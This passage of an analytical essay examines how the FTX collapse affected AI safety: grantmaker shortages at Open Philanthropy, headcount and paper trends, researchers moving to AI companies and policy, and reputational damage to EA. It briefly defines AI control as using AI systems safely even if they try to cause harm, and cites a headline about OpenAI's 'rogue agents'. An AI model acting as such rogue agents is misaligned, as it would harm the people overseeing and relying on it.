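If grantmakers were so scarce, FTX's money may not have mattered much, because Open Philanthropy had a lot of money it wasn't managing to spend. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, it conceded that its "rate of spending was too slow" on technical safety, partly because it had struggled to hire senior people.

Later events support this explanation. Over about a year, Open Philanthropy's technical safety team tripled, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, reported that the value it got per dollar stayed about the same. Funders normally pick the best projects first, so they get less for each dollar as they spend more. If value per dollar held steady while spending more than tripled, there were probably plenty of good projects that nobody had had time to examine.

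Two caveats apply. Some of the 2025 projects may not have existed in 2024, when the field was smaller. The team was also assessing its own work, in a post meant to persuade people to become grantmakers.

The staff shortage has outlasted the money shortage. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told potential applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. It had to extend the application deadline because too few people applied.

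A commenter who had done temporary grantmaking for SFF found this hard to believe. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including the AI evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't find them if temporary grantmakers could after a month or two of work.

In its reply, Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may already have a grant and be waiting for someone to review its new plans, or it may be waiting for a renewal. It may have a worthwhile use for more money that still falls below the funding bar. Or it may not want to take more from Coefficient Giving until it has found other donors, whose money is scarcer. More grantmaking staff would solve the first two problems. Solving the last would require another large donor like FTX, which filled that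 role only briefly.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy had money but too few people to assess projects, while the LTFF had projects its managers had already assessed but too little money to fund them. A $2.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy would have closed the LTFF's remaining funding gap for six months. Habryka made a similar point in September 2023, arguing that Open Philanthropy could only fill the gap by making a large grant to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy preferred to match other people's donations because it wanted the fund to be self-reliant.

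That was a reasonable aim, but it means FTX's collapse didn't leave those projects unfunded on its own. The collapse removed one source of money for small projects, and a wealthy funder then chose not to replace all of it.

### What the headcounts can and can't detect

If the shortage slowed the field, the number of people working on AI safety should show some trace of it. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the total at about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. Three years later, his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Policy and governance work grew fastest, but technical work also doubled, growing about 26% a year.

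McAleese also compared the new count with a forecast from the model he built before the collapse. The model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he found 604. On the face of it, the field beat the forecast by about a quarter.

I wouldn't put it so strongly.

In the 2024 forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese gave the old model's growth rate as 28% a year. At that rate, his own count of 300 would have grown to 629 people in three years, slightly more than he found. The lower forecast probably comes from a fitted curve that was below his actual count for 2022. Technical headcount seems to have stayed close to its earlier trend.

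That is evidence against a large and lasting slowdown, but a smaller or shorter one is still possible. The old trend doesn't reflect the surge of interest in AI after 2022. If the field only kept to that trend while far more people wanted to join, it may still have grown more slowly than it could have.

The two counts also differ in what they include. McAleese counted only 100 non-technical people in 2022, but organisations that already existed then account for about 290 of the roughly 490 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 table. Those organisations may have grown a lot, but the later count is probably also broader. Its technical total includes staff in all sorts of roles at places such as MATS and Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers.

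Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, thought its 10 listed full-time equivalents should be about 18, and pointed out that many Chinese groups and academics were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed full-time equivalents were relevant.

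The 2022 estimate made a separate allowance for independent researchers, while the 2025 table lists organisations and just a few individuals. That is a bigger problem for this question because the later count is most likely to miss people living on small grants, who were the most exposed to the collapse.

New organisations might be a more sensitive measure, since a new group needs money before it has a track record. The table below shows the founding dates in McAleese's list of technical organisations and the number of AI safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences.

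| Year | Technical organisations founded | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 14 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 15 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 5 (to September) | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | no data | 999 (two conferences of three) | 8.3% |

The number of organisations founded dipped in 2023, as the argument predicts, but only by four or five. If the field founds 13 a year on average, chance alone will produce a year with ten or fewer about a quarter of the time. The organisations founded in 2023 also had more staff in 2025 than the surviving ones from 2022, with about 136 full-time equivalents compared with 117, though 50 of the 136 work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

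McAleese's list would probably also miss any group that started on FTX money in mid-2022 and closed the following spring. He found organisations through web searches in 2025, and the only three closures he records all happened in 2024.

The number of papers doubled in 2023 and then more than tripled in 2024. A conference paper often reports work that began a year or so earlier, so the loss of funding in November 2022 would have affected the number of papers mainly in late 2023 and 2024, when it was growing very fast.

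Still, most of that growth came from university and company researchers with no traceable link to the safety organisations and their funders, so it is weak evidence of how a MATS graduate who failed to get a grant fared. Some topics also barely appear at these conferences. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has only nine papers in the collection. A shortage of LTFF grants could have seriously harmed work on such topics without visibly changing the totals.

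### What a year's delay would cost

If the collapse delayed the growth of technical AI safety by a full year, the field would have about 105 fewer technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese estimates that their number grows by 21% a year in the long run, so there would be 604 without the delay and 604 ÷ 1.21, or about 499, with it.

If the delayed field then kept growing at 21% a year, it would always be a year behind, and the gap would widen to about 186 people by 2028. It would have to grow faster to catch up, which would take a little over two and a half years at 30% a year.

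Even then, the field doesn't recover the lost work. The yearly gaps from 2023 to 2025 add up to about 260 person-years of research. Some of the missing people would also have been experienced enough by 2026 to supervise newcomers, and a shortage of mentors can slow a field's growth even after funding returns.

The real delay was probably much shorter than a year. If the 2023 dip in new organisations was not chance, and the four or five missing groups would have reached the average size of those founded around that time, the field lost about 40 people, or about four months of growth at 21%. This estimate leaves out independent researchers and slower hiring at existing organisations, so the delay could have been longer, but it could also have been zero.

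The sooner one expects very powerful AI, the more a few months matter. Someone who expects it in 2045, unlike someone who expects it in 2027, can assume that the field will have caught up long before then or that something else will have limited its size. Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that many employees of frontier AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, 2023 was one of the last years in which a new researcher had time to learn the field and still contribute much.

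But short timelines make Open Philanthropy's slow spending an even bigger problem than the loss of the Future Fund. If Open Philanthropy had been able to make technical safety grants in 2024 at its 2025 rate, the field would have had about $100 million more that year. The Future Fund, at its 2022 pace, would have given AI safety about $77 million.

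## The case that work moved to policy and to AI companies

AI companies were hiring in 2023, so researchers who couldn't get grants could look for work there. If enough of them took those jobs, the FTX collapse may have changed where AI safety work happens, even if it barely changed how much is done. A separate claim is that the remaining funders and politicians' new interest in AI pulled the field from technical research towards policy.

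Few people have argued in print that AI safety work moved to policy or to AI companies. The claim about companies rests mostly on forum comments from 2023, and the claim about policy is mostly inferred from headcounts.

### From grants to salaries

In August 2023, while the LTFF was appealing for donations, a potential donor explained why they were holding back $300,000 to $400,000. According to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), the donor suspected that AI safety money actually helped make AI more powerful, and disliked the ties between Anthropic and some people mentioned in the appeal.

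One of the LTFF's fund managers, who also worked on safety standards for AI companies, replied that the lack of LTFF money was probably sending more researchers to Anthropic. The manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capability teams, which make its models more powerful, because they wanted "a safety-adjacent job with a minimal amount of security". The manager also suspected that a good fraction of the people the LTFF wanted to support but couldn't would be much less likely to join a company if they had a grant.

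This is the clearest statement of the claim, and it comes from someone who was reading the applications. But it is an impression from conversations, offered in defence of a fundraising appeal, and it doesn't mention FTX. Blaming FTX also requires assuming that its collapse caused the LTFF's shortage, and the fund's managers thought the collapse was only part of the cause.

Another LTFF manager agreed, but only about the applicants the fund was rejecting at the time. With more money, the fund would also pay newcomers to learn the necessary skills. This manager thought those grants were more likely to end up advancing AI capabilities than grants to people who could already work at Anthropic but chose not to. More funding can therefore keep experienced researchers out of AI companies but also train newcomers who go on to join them.

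The MATS mentoring programme shows how hard it is to separate these effects. According to Linch and calebp, it had produced several full-time alignment researchers at established organisations, and a smaller number who worked independently or started something new. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a post by one of the fund's managers, reports that by late 2024 more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort were applying to the LTFF. The grants let them continue their research and build a track record while they applied for jobs. Many of them would therefore have ended up with an employer anyway, though not getting a grant might have made them take a job sooner, or take whatever job was available. Comparing the share of graduates who joined frontier companies before and after the collapse would settle this, but neither source gives those figures.

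The LTFF's remaining funding gap in September 2023 was equal to about 80 grants over six months. If a third of the applicants for those grants took company jobs they would otherwise have turned down, that would be about 27 people. The real number would be lower because some of the grants were for other causes and FTX only partly caused the gap, but the gap also lasted longer than six months. A few dozen people is a plausible guess, and that would matter in a field of this size.

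### Security or money?

Company jobs also pay better, and no realistic grant programme would have changed that. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* puts the typical stipend at about $100,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had offered AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. Those offers went to a few star researchers, not to ordinary safety staff, whose pay is much harder to compare because few figures are public. Still, the offers show how hard companies were competing for people with the skills that technical safety research needs.

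The FTX collapse could have pushed researchers out if they left for security, because it removed a fast and generous funder. If they left for money, the cause was the AI investment boom, which would have happened with or without the Future Fund.

Some of the people who moved were among the least exposed in the field to a shortage of grants. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, and now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on preparing for very capable AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is a farewell post from a researcher on Open Philanthropy's "worldview investigations" team, which studied how advanced AI might change the world. Both may have moved because they thought the most important decisions were now being made inside the companies.

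### The companies were already hiring

People began moving to AI companies well before November 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used them before Lightcone decided to close them in early 2023. Habryka and Pace (2023) published internal messages about the reasons for the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

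Oliver Habryka wrote one of them in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. In it he worried that people concerned about AI risk were themselves responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In January 2023 he added that the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A participant in the discussion that followed wrote that a huge part of what the offices did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

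The people who described this connection regretted it and may have exaggerated it, and they gave no count of who went where. But the offices had been open for 15 months when FTX collapsed, so if the description is even roughly right, the collapse didn't start this shift. FTX also did little to counter the companies' influence, since it put about 16 times as much money into Anthropic as the Future Fund gave to AI safety.

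The collapse could still have sped up the move to policy and AI companies. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka described strong pressure in the Bay Area to hold approved views and display good judgement. He thought this pressure had become particularly harsh since the fall of FTX, because money was scarcer and more projects were in danger. People who depend on the good opinion of a few grantmakers have an extra reason to want a salaried job.

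### How much of the field works at the companies

If a large part of the field had moved into the companies, their safety teams should account for much of its growth since 2022. The list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives these estimates, shown here with the number of safety papers at leading machine learning conferences since 2019 that had at least one author from the company:

| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 (FTEs) | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 |
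|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 51 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 74 |
| Meta | 5 | no figure |

The four teams had about 90 FTEs, or 15% of the technical field. That is a single snapshot, so it doesn't show how fast the teams grew. But technical safety work grew by about 300 FTEs between 2022 and 2025, so even if all 90 FTEs were added after the collapse, the companies would account for less than a third of the increase.

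McAleese's figures for individual organisations are rough, so the company numbers could easily be too low. The figures also leave out everyone who went to work on capabilities. Those moves worried the LTFF manager most, because the field loses such people altogether, and nobody seems to have counted how many people made them.

The companies' share was larger when measured by cost. McAleese estimated that the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The three long-standing philanthropic funders gave about $80 million in 2023, so on the central estimate the companies paid for a little over a quarter of the combined total. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* also says company teams pay for "a large fraction" of technical safety work, and warns that people hoping for a job at a company may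 become less willing to criticise it.

The companies' role looks more modest in the conference papers. The three companies' totals add up to 232, about 10% of all the safety papers in the collection, or less if some papers had authors from two of them. DeepMind's researchers led only 42 of its 107 papers and were co-authors or mentors on the rest. MATS, which was counted even if a paper only thanked it, came first with 48. Many researchers evidently work with the companies without moving to them. But the totals cover all years since 2019, so they don't show whether anything changed after FTX failed. Companies also publish much of their safety work outside these conferences.

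Company jobs were not always secure either. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up the following spring after both its leaders left. By August 2024 nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). A researcher who had joined OpenAI to escape the uncertainty of six-month grants might have been looking for work again within a year.

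### Company money for outside researchers

AI companies also began funding outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's $10 million fund of 2023 was mainly for new ways to evaluate models and to "red-team" them (attack them to find weaknesses). OpenAI's $10 million programme was open to university labs, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. It covered topics such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

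Together the two programmes gave about $13 million in 2024, or 12% of McAleese's total for the field. That is well under half of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety in five months. The programmes also weren't a good substitute for someone who needed a small grant quickly. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* says that programmes like OpenAI's tend to be short-lived and often have large minimum grants.

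Independence was a further problem. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fundraising page written soon after the Forum's announcement, argues that companies have an incentive to prefer safety research that also improves their finances. For example, a company gains directly from a method for making models follow instructions more reliably, but loses from equally good research showing that it should delay its next model. The Future Fund also had such conflicts because FTX owned a stake in Anthropic, but its regrantors didn't answer to an AI company.

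By 2026, the funding shortage that is said to have driven researchers into companies was easing. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will have a full-time team and make fast grants to early-stage projects. EA Funds expects donations to grow sharply soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use the money well. If insecure funding pushed researchers into companies, some should now return to grant-funded work. If few do, pay or influence was probably the stronger attraction.

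### Where the Future Fund's own staff went

The Future Fund's team lost their jobs because of the collapse, so in their case at least, it clearly caused the move. Leopold Aschenbrenner described the experience as "from one day to the next, it was all gone" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). Goldman also notes that there is no evidence anyone at the fund knew FTX's money was stolen.

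Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team within months. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says he shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers and was really fired for a memo criticising the company's security, which OpenAI denies. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon, and started a hedge fund to invest on that basis. Carl Shulman, a veteran researcher on AI risk, became its director of research. Some safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the fund grew to $45 billion and nearly failed in July 2026, when it lost 67% in a month. It had about $10 billion left.

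Avital Balwit, another member of the Future Fund's team, went to Anthropic and became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Two others went into policy and law. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and later founded the Secure AI Project. Ketan Ramakrishnan is now an associate professor at Yale Law School. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ketan Ramakrishnan*, he writes about AI regulation and is helping the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, draft principles on who is liable when AI causes harm.

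Two of the four went to AI companies and two to policy or law, which fits the claims in this section. But the careers of four well-connected grantmakers are weak evidence of what happened to researchers living on small grants. They show more directly that the field lost grantmakers, since none of these jobs involved giving money away, at a time when Open Philanthropy was struggling to find people who could.

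### The growth of policy work

In 2022, McAleese counted three technical AI safety workers for every non-technical one. By 2025, the ratio was about six to five, as non-technical work had grown from about 100 to 500 full-time equivalents. His charts show this growth speeding up around 2023, just after the FTX collapse. The number of researchers who label their work as AI governance on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 to more than 300.

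Much of this growth has nothing to do with charitable funders. McAleese's 2025 list includes 50 full-time-equivalent staff at the European AI Office, 25 policy staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That makes 85 people in government bodies, or 100 if two Chinese bodies on the list also count. None of these bodies existed before 2023.

The 85 to 100 people at government bodies make up 17% to 20% of the non-technical field in 2025 and 21% to 25% of its apparent growth since 2022. But the 2025 count is broader than the 2022 count, which inflates the growth, so it is fairer to count only organisations founded in 2023 or later. Government bodies account for 44% to 51% of the 195 FTEs at those organisations.

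Governments created these posts because AI had suddenly become a political issue. The British government alone announced £100 million for its new AI taskforce in April 2023, more than the Future Fund had ever committed to AI safety. Some of the people who filled the posts may have been looking for work because of FTX's collapse, but the posts would have existed anyway.

That leaves roughly 95 to 110 FTEs at new organisations outside government. The largest include Pause AI (20 FTEs), which campaigns for a halt to AI development, as well as SaferAI (14) and ControlAI (10). These are the groups that might have grown partly because donors' priorities changed.

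### Did the remaining funders prefer policy?

There is some evidence that funders shifted toward policy. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* observed in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy funded little technical AI safety work compared with the rest of its spending on global catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy's technical grants more than tripled after it hired more grantmakers, which is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for policy.

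Donors also had reasons unrelated to FTX to favour policy work. The post *Where I Am Donating in 2024* argues that alignment research probably won't be finished before AI far surpasses human abilities, so the urgent task is to get governments to slow AI development. ChatGPT made this argument much more persuasive because it made powerful AI seem closer and politicians began to listen.

The timing also counts against the claim. Coefficient Giving appointed its first managing director of public policy only in July 2026 (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). The job covers US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth. A funder that had turned sharply towards policy in response to FTX's collapse would probably not have waited more than three and a half years to create that post.

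Some kinds of policy work also struggled badly. Thomas Larsen made the kind of move the claim describes. He had been a contract alignment researcher and went on to run the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US government for strong legislation. But the center later closed. It blamed hiring mistakes and also funders, who it said set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research. The center had an obvious interest in blaming its funders, but a general shift towards policy should have made its work easier.

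### The political donor who disappeared

The collapse may even have reduced policy work, because Bankman-Fried was a large political donor. Goldman lists AI governance research among the causes he supported, and the Future Fund's areas of interest included relations between great powers.

Political money is unusually hard to replace. Under US tax law, an ordinary charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates. Another type of nonprofit can lobby freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it, and private foundations have strong legal reasons to avoid paying for lobbying. Lobbying groups therefore depend heavily on rich individuals willing to spend their own money on politics. Bankman-Fried was one of the few people in the field's circle who was clearly willing to do so. Years later, forum writers were still complaining that research charities had plenty of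 money while lobbying groups were short of it, and urging individual donors to give to the lobbying groups instead.

It is uncertain how much funding AI policy lost in the collapse. The Future Fund gave more to reducing biological risks than to AI, and if Bankman-Fried's political giving had followed the same priorities, AI might have received only a small part of it. Still, the collapse removed whatever money he would have spent on AI lobbying, while the growth in policy jobs came largely from governments that had never depended on his money.

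## Reputation and what the main funder stopped supporting

Bankman-Fried's political donations ended with FTX, but people still associated him with the causes he had supported. Some people think the most lasting damage was to trust. In their view, the scandal tied AI safety to a fraudster, made donors cautious, led organisations to play down their links to EA and made it easier for political opponents to attack the field.

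Most of the published evidence is about EA, not AI safety. The biggest change for AI safety came in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, but it is much less clear that FTX caused this.

### Fewer donors, pledges and readers

The most detailed attempt to measure the damage is *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), posted on an EA forum 11 months after the bankruptcy. It compared public data from before and after November 2022 and found that many measures had stopped growing or started to fall.

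From 2017 until the collapse, more people donated through EA Funds each month than in the same month a year earlier. At the start of 2023 the number of donors was about 10% lower than a year earlier, and by September it was about 20% lower. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away 10% of their income, fell by about 70%. The EA newsletter went from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153, although the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later corrected its data and said the number of subscribers had been flat since mid-2023.

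The author blamed FTX mainly because so many measures changed direction at the same time. Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value in the year before the collapse, and falling cryptocurrency prices wouldn't explain why people stopped reading a newsletter.

Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, agreed that FTX had done more damage than people in EA commonly recognised, but he thought the analysis overstated the damage. The board of the charity's parent organisation had told the charity to pause its end-of-year campaigns as part of the legal response to the crisis. CEA and other groups also cut back their outreach. A drop in pledges after a charity stops asking for them may still be due to FTX, but it is weak evidence about trust. The comparison also started from an unusually high point, because a book by Will MacAskill had brought EA a lot of publicity shortly before the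 collapse.

Other organisations did better. At 80,000 Hours, website visits and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter.

Freeman saw signs of lost trust among existing supporters. Committed donors and well-known advocates had become less willing to recommend Giving What We Can. He thought this was a bigger problem than the public connecting EA with FTX, which few people did. In early 2023, about 1% of Americans who had heard of EA mentioned FTX when asked about EA.

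The decline has since largely reversed. Li (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20% to 25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, and the newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers by early 2026, up from about 58,700 in September 2023. Use of the EA Forum stayed flat. CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024, so FTX doesn't explain all of the earlier decline.

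The head of Giving What We Can said in 2026 that it had taken "a hit from FTX" but had "more than recovered", according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*.

### What EA members told researchers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, added questions about FTX to its regular survey of the EA community in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* put respondents' average satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a 10-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. About 31% had substantially lost trust in EA leaders or public figures, and 38% said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA publicly. Only 25% said it had given them concerns about EA's principles.

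People who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, tended to be less concerned and less likely to distance themselves from EA. This is the survey's most direct evidence about people interested in AI safety, and it suggests that the FTX collapse reduced their trust less than other members'.

The respondents chose to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. Angry members may have been more likely to respond, but the angriest may already have left. The survey also closed before other scandals became public in early 2023.

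A smaller survey of 398 people, from December 2023 to January 2024, found satisfaction at 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse. According to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Only about 4% had stopped working on EA projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. These figures don't show how many made those changes because of FTX.

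Of the 304 respondents who explained why they were dissatisfied with EA, 18% named its scandals as a very important reason, and nearly as many (16%) named an excessive focus on AI and other long-term risks.

Average satisfaction was 7.11 in the larger 2024 survey, close to 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The 2022 average includes answers from before and after the collapse, so it doesn't show the full initial drop. Still, satisfaction among people who remained in the community had largely recovered within two years.

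### Why these figures say little about AI safety

Someone can stop calling themselves an effective altruist and keep the same AI safety job. The survey results suggest this was common in EA generally, since far more people dropped the name than stopped the work. But Rethink Priorities didn't report separate figures for people working on AI safety, and neither survey covered researchers who had never belonged to EA.

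The loss of small donors also could not have changed AI safety's total funding much, though it hurt the LTFF and its applicants. According to the forum analysis, the LTFF received about $2.2 million in donations in the first nine months of 2023. The three long-standing funders gave AI safety about $80 million that year.

One reader of the forum analysis pointed out that public interest in AI risk rose sharply in 2023, so EA should have grown faster than usual. By that reasoning, EA missed out on growth even if its numbers stayed flat. Some people who would otherwise have entered AI safety through EA may never have joined the field. Others probably joined through universities, AI companies or government, but the EA figures don't measure how many.

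### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that it no longer planned to enter new causes by default. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. By that estimate, the cuts, which included some work on animal welfare, came to less than $30 million a year across all causes.

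That is a small part of the funder's budget, but the cuts fell heavily on certain groups. The fullest account for AI safety comes from Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which he wrote after helping SFF choose its 2024 grants. He listed four categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding and five others that it didn't fund, or didn't fund fully:

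| Kind of work | Good Ventures' position | Todd's examples or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Stopped funding many | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Problems that would remain even if AI did what people wanted | Stopped funding | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive growth |
| The rationality community | Stopped funding | LessWrong, Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
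| Outreach to high schools | Stopped funding | Non-Trivial |
| Think tanks outside the US | Gap for many | They don't want to appear under American influence |
| Technical safety nonprofits | Probably underfunded | Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring grantmakers |
| Political campaigns | Not funded | Foundations can't contribute to them |
| Work below Open Philanthropy's funding bar | Not funded | Most research on agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents reason |
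| Nuclear security | Not funded | Less cost-effective on average than direct work on AI |

The rationality community is a network of people interested in clear thinking, many of whom worried about AI risk long before it was a common concern. It overlaps with EA, and LessWrong is its main forum.

Todd guessed that many organisations in these nine categories could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic capital. He also estimated that, to get funding in SFF's 2024 round, they had to promise roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as organisations that Good Ventures would support. SFF gave out more than $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but still couldn't fill all the gaps.

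Both numbers are one adviser's estimates covering all nine categories. Good Ventures was absent from the last five for reasons such as legal limits and a lack of staff, so the 2024 withdrawals explain only part of the funding shortage.

Some of the withdrawals were also temporary. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open to supporting work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Moskovitz was among the first backers of Lightcone Commons in 2026, which suggests his break with the rationality community wasn't complete.

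### Moskovitz's reasons and his critics

Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public exchange with grantees and other EA members. He said that grants caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which were harder to replace than the money. For years, he said, money had felt almost unlimited, and Good Ventures had assumed that its other resources were too.

In San Francisco, for example, people blamed Moskovitz for supporting a controversial district attorney. His connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed the attorney. He concluded that the public would hold him responsible for whatever his grantees did, even if someone else had chosen them. He had once proposed giving an independent fund a large endowment to support unusual projects, but his team told him it was naive to think this would deflect critics. He remained sympathetic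 to the idea and said Good Ventures might return to it in some years if it couldn't bring in enough other funders.

He also had specific objections to some of the areas. He feared that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He disliked the rationalist habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its associations and the person who holds it, because he thought it made room for fringe views. He was tired of finding out that he had paid to give people he loathed a platform.

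Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't value these areas or feared for their reputation. Moskovitz at first called the point about reputation basically right, but he withdrew that answer when readers took it to mean that he cared only about public relations.

Habryka called the new policy closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities. He argued that the dropped areas included the core of the intellectual community behind much of EA's impact. He also thought unusual ideas had attracted other major donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, so abandoning those ideas would hurt the field beyond the loss of the grants. Habryka had a direct stake because Lightcone had lost funding. But Moskovitz agreed that sweeping cuts had been necessary, since he couldn't assess everyone in the community himself.

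People also disagreed about how politics affected funding. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion about the cuts, one participant thought Moskovitz disliked the rationalist brand because it attracted people on the right. Open Philanthropy's AI policy lead, lukeprog, confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. However, he said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy knew too few people suited to this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect rejection may never write a proposal.

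### Was FTX a reason for the cuts?

Neither Moskovitz nor Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave FTX as the reason for the withdrawals. Berger didn't mention FTX when he explained the decision, but Moskovitz brought it up in two related arguments.

He said that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after it disappeared he became fixated again on the lack of other funders. He wanted more donors to share the work of choosing and defending controversial grants. He also complained that having another large foundation hadn't protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

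These remarks make it plausible that FTX contributed to Moskovitz's frustration, but they don't show that he would have kept funding these areas if FTX had survived. The cuts came well over a year after the collapse, and the examples he gave were about local politics, offensive speakers and insect welfare. He also said he was anxious about retribution for his national political work. Another participant noted that most of the recent bad press had been about AI risk or FTX and billionaire philanthropy, while Good Ventures was cutting funding for areas that had drawn little attention. A funder trying mainly to distance himself from FTX would have had more reason to withdraw from AI safety as a whole, but Moskovitz said AI safety deserved more of his attention.

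There is a stronger case that FTX's collapse made the cuts hurt more. The Future Fund had given Lightcone $2 million and was willing to fund unusual projects. If it had still existed in 2024, some of the groups that lost Good Ventures' support could have applied there. This argument assumes that the Future Fund would have kept the same funding priorities, but it doesn't depend on Moskovitz's reasoning.

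### Distance from the EA name

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name in November 2025, had a reason to want a separate identity whether or not FTX had failed. Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he wanted it to serve several important donors and not be synonymous with Good Ventures. The old name also didn't refer to EA, so the change is weaker evidence of another attempt to escape the scandal than it might seem.

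In September 2026 Berger told the news outlet Semafor that the EA name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended the movement's underlying goal. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported the remark and noted that early sympathy for EA had put his organisation years ahead on AI safety but had also made it a target.

Berger's remark and the survey evidence suggest that the EA name had become a liability. The 38% of members who became less willing to associate with EA publicly show that FTX contributed to this. But an AI safety organisation might avoid the name for other reasons, such as wanting to work with both political parties or to hire people with no interest in EA.

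### Bankman-Fried in political attacks

Critics still use Bankman-Fried's fraud against EA and the AI organisations connected with it. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), published as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, put him at the top of a long case against EA. Torres, a former EA supporter, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

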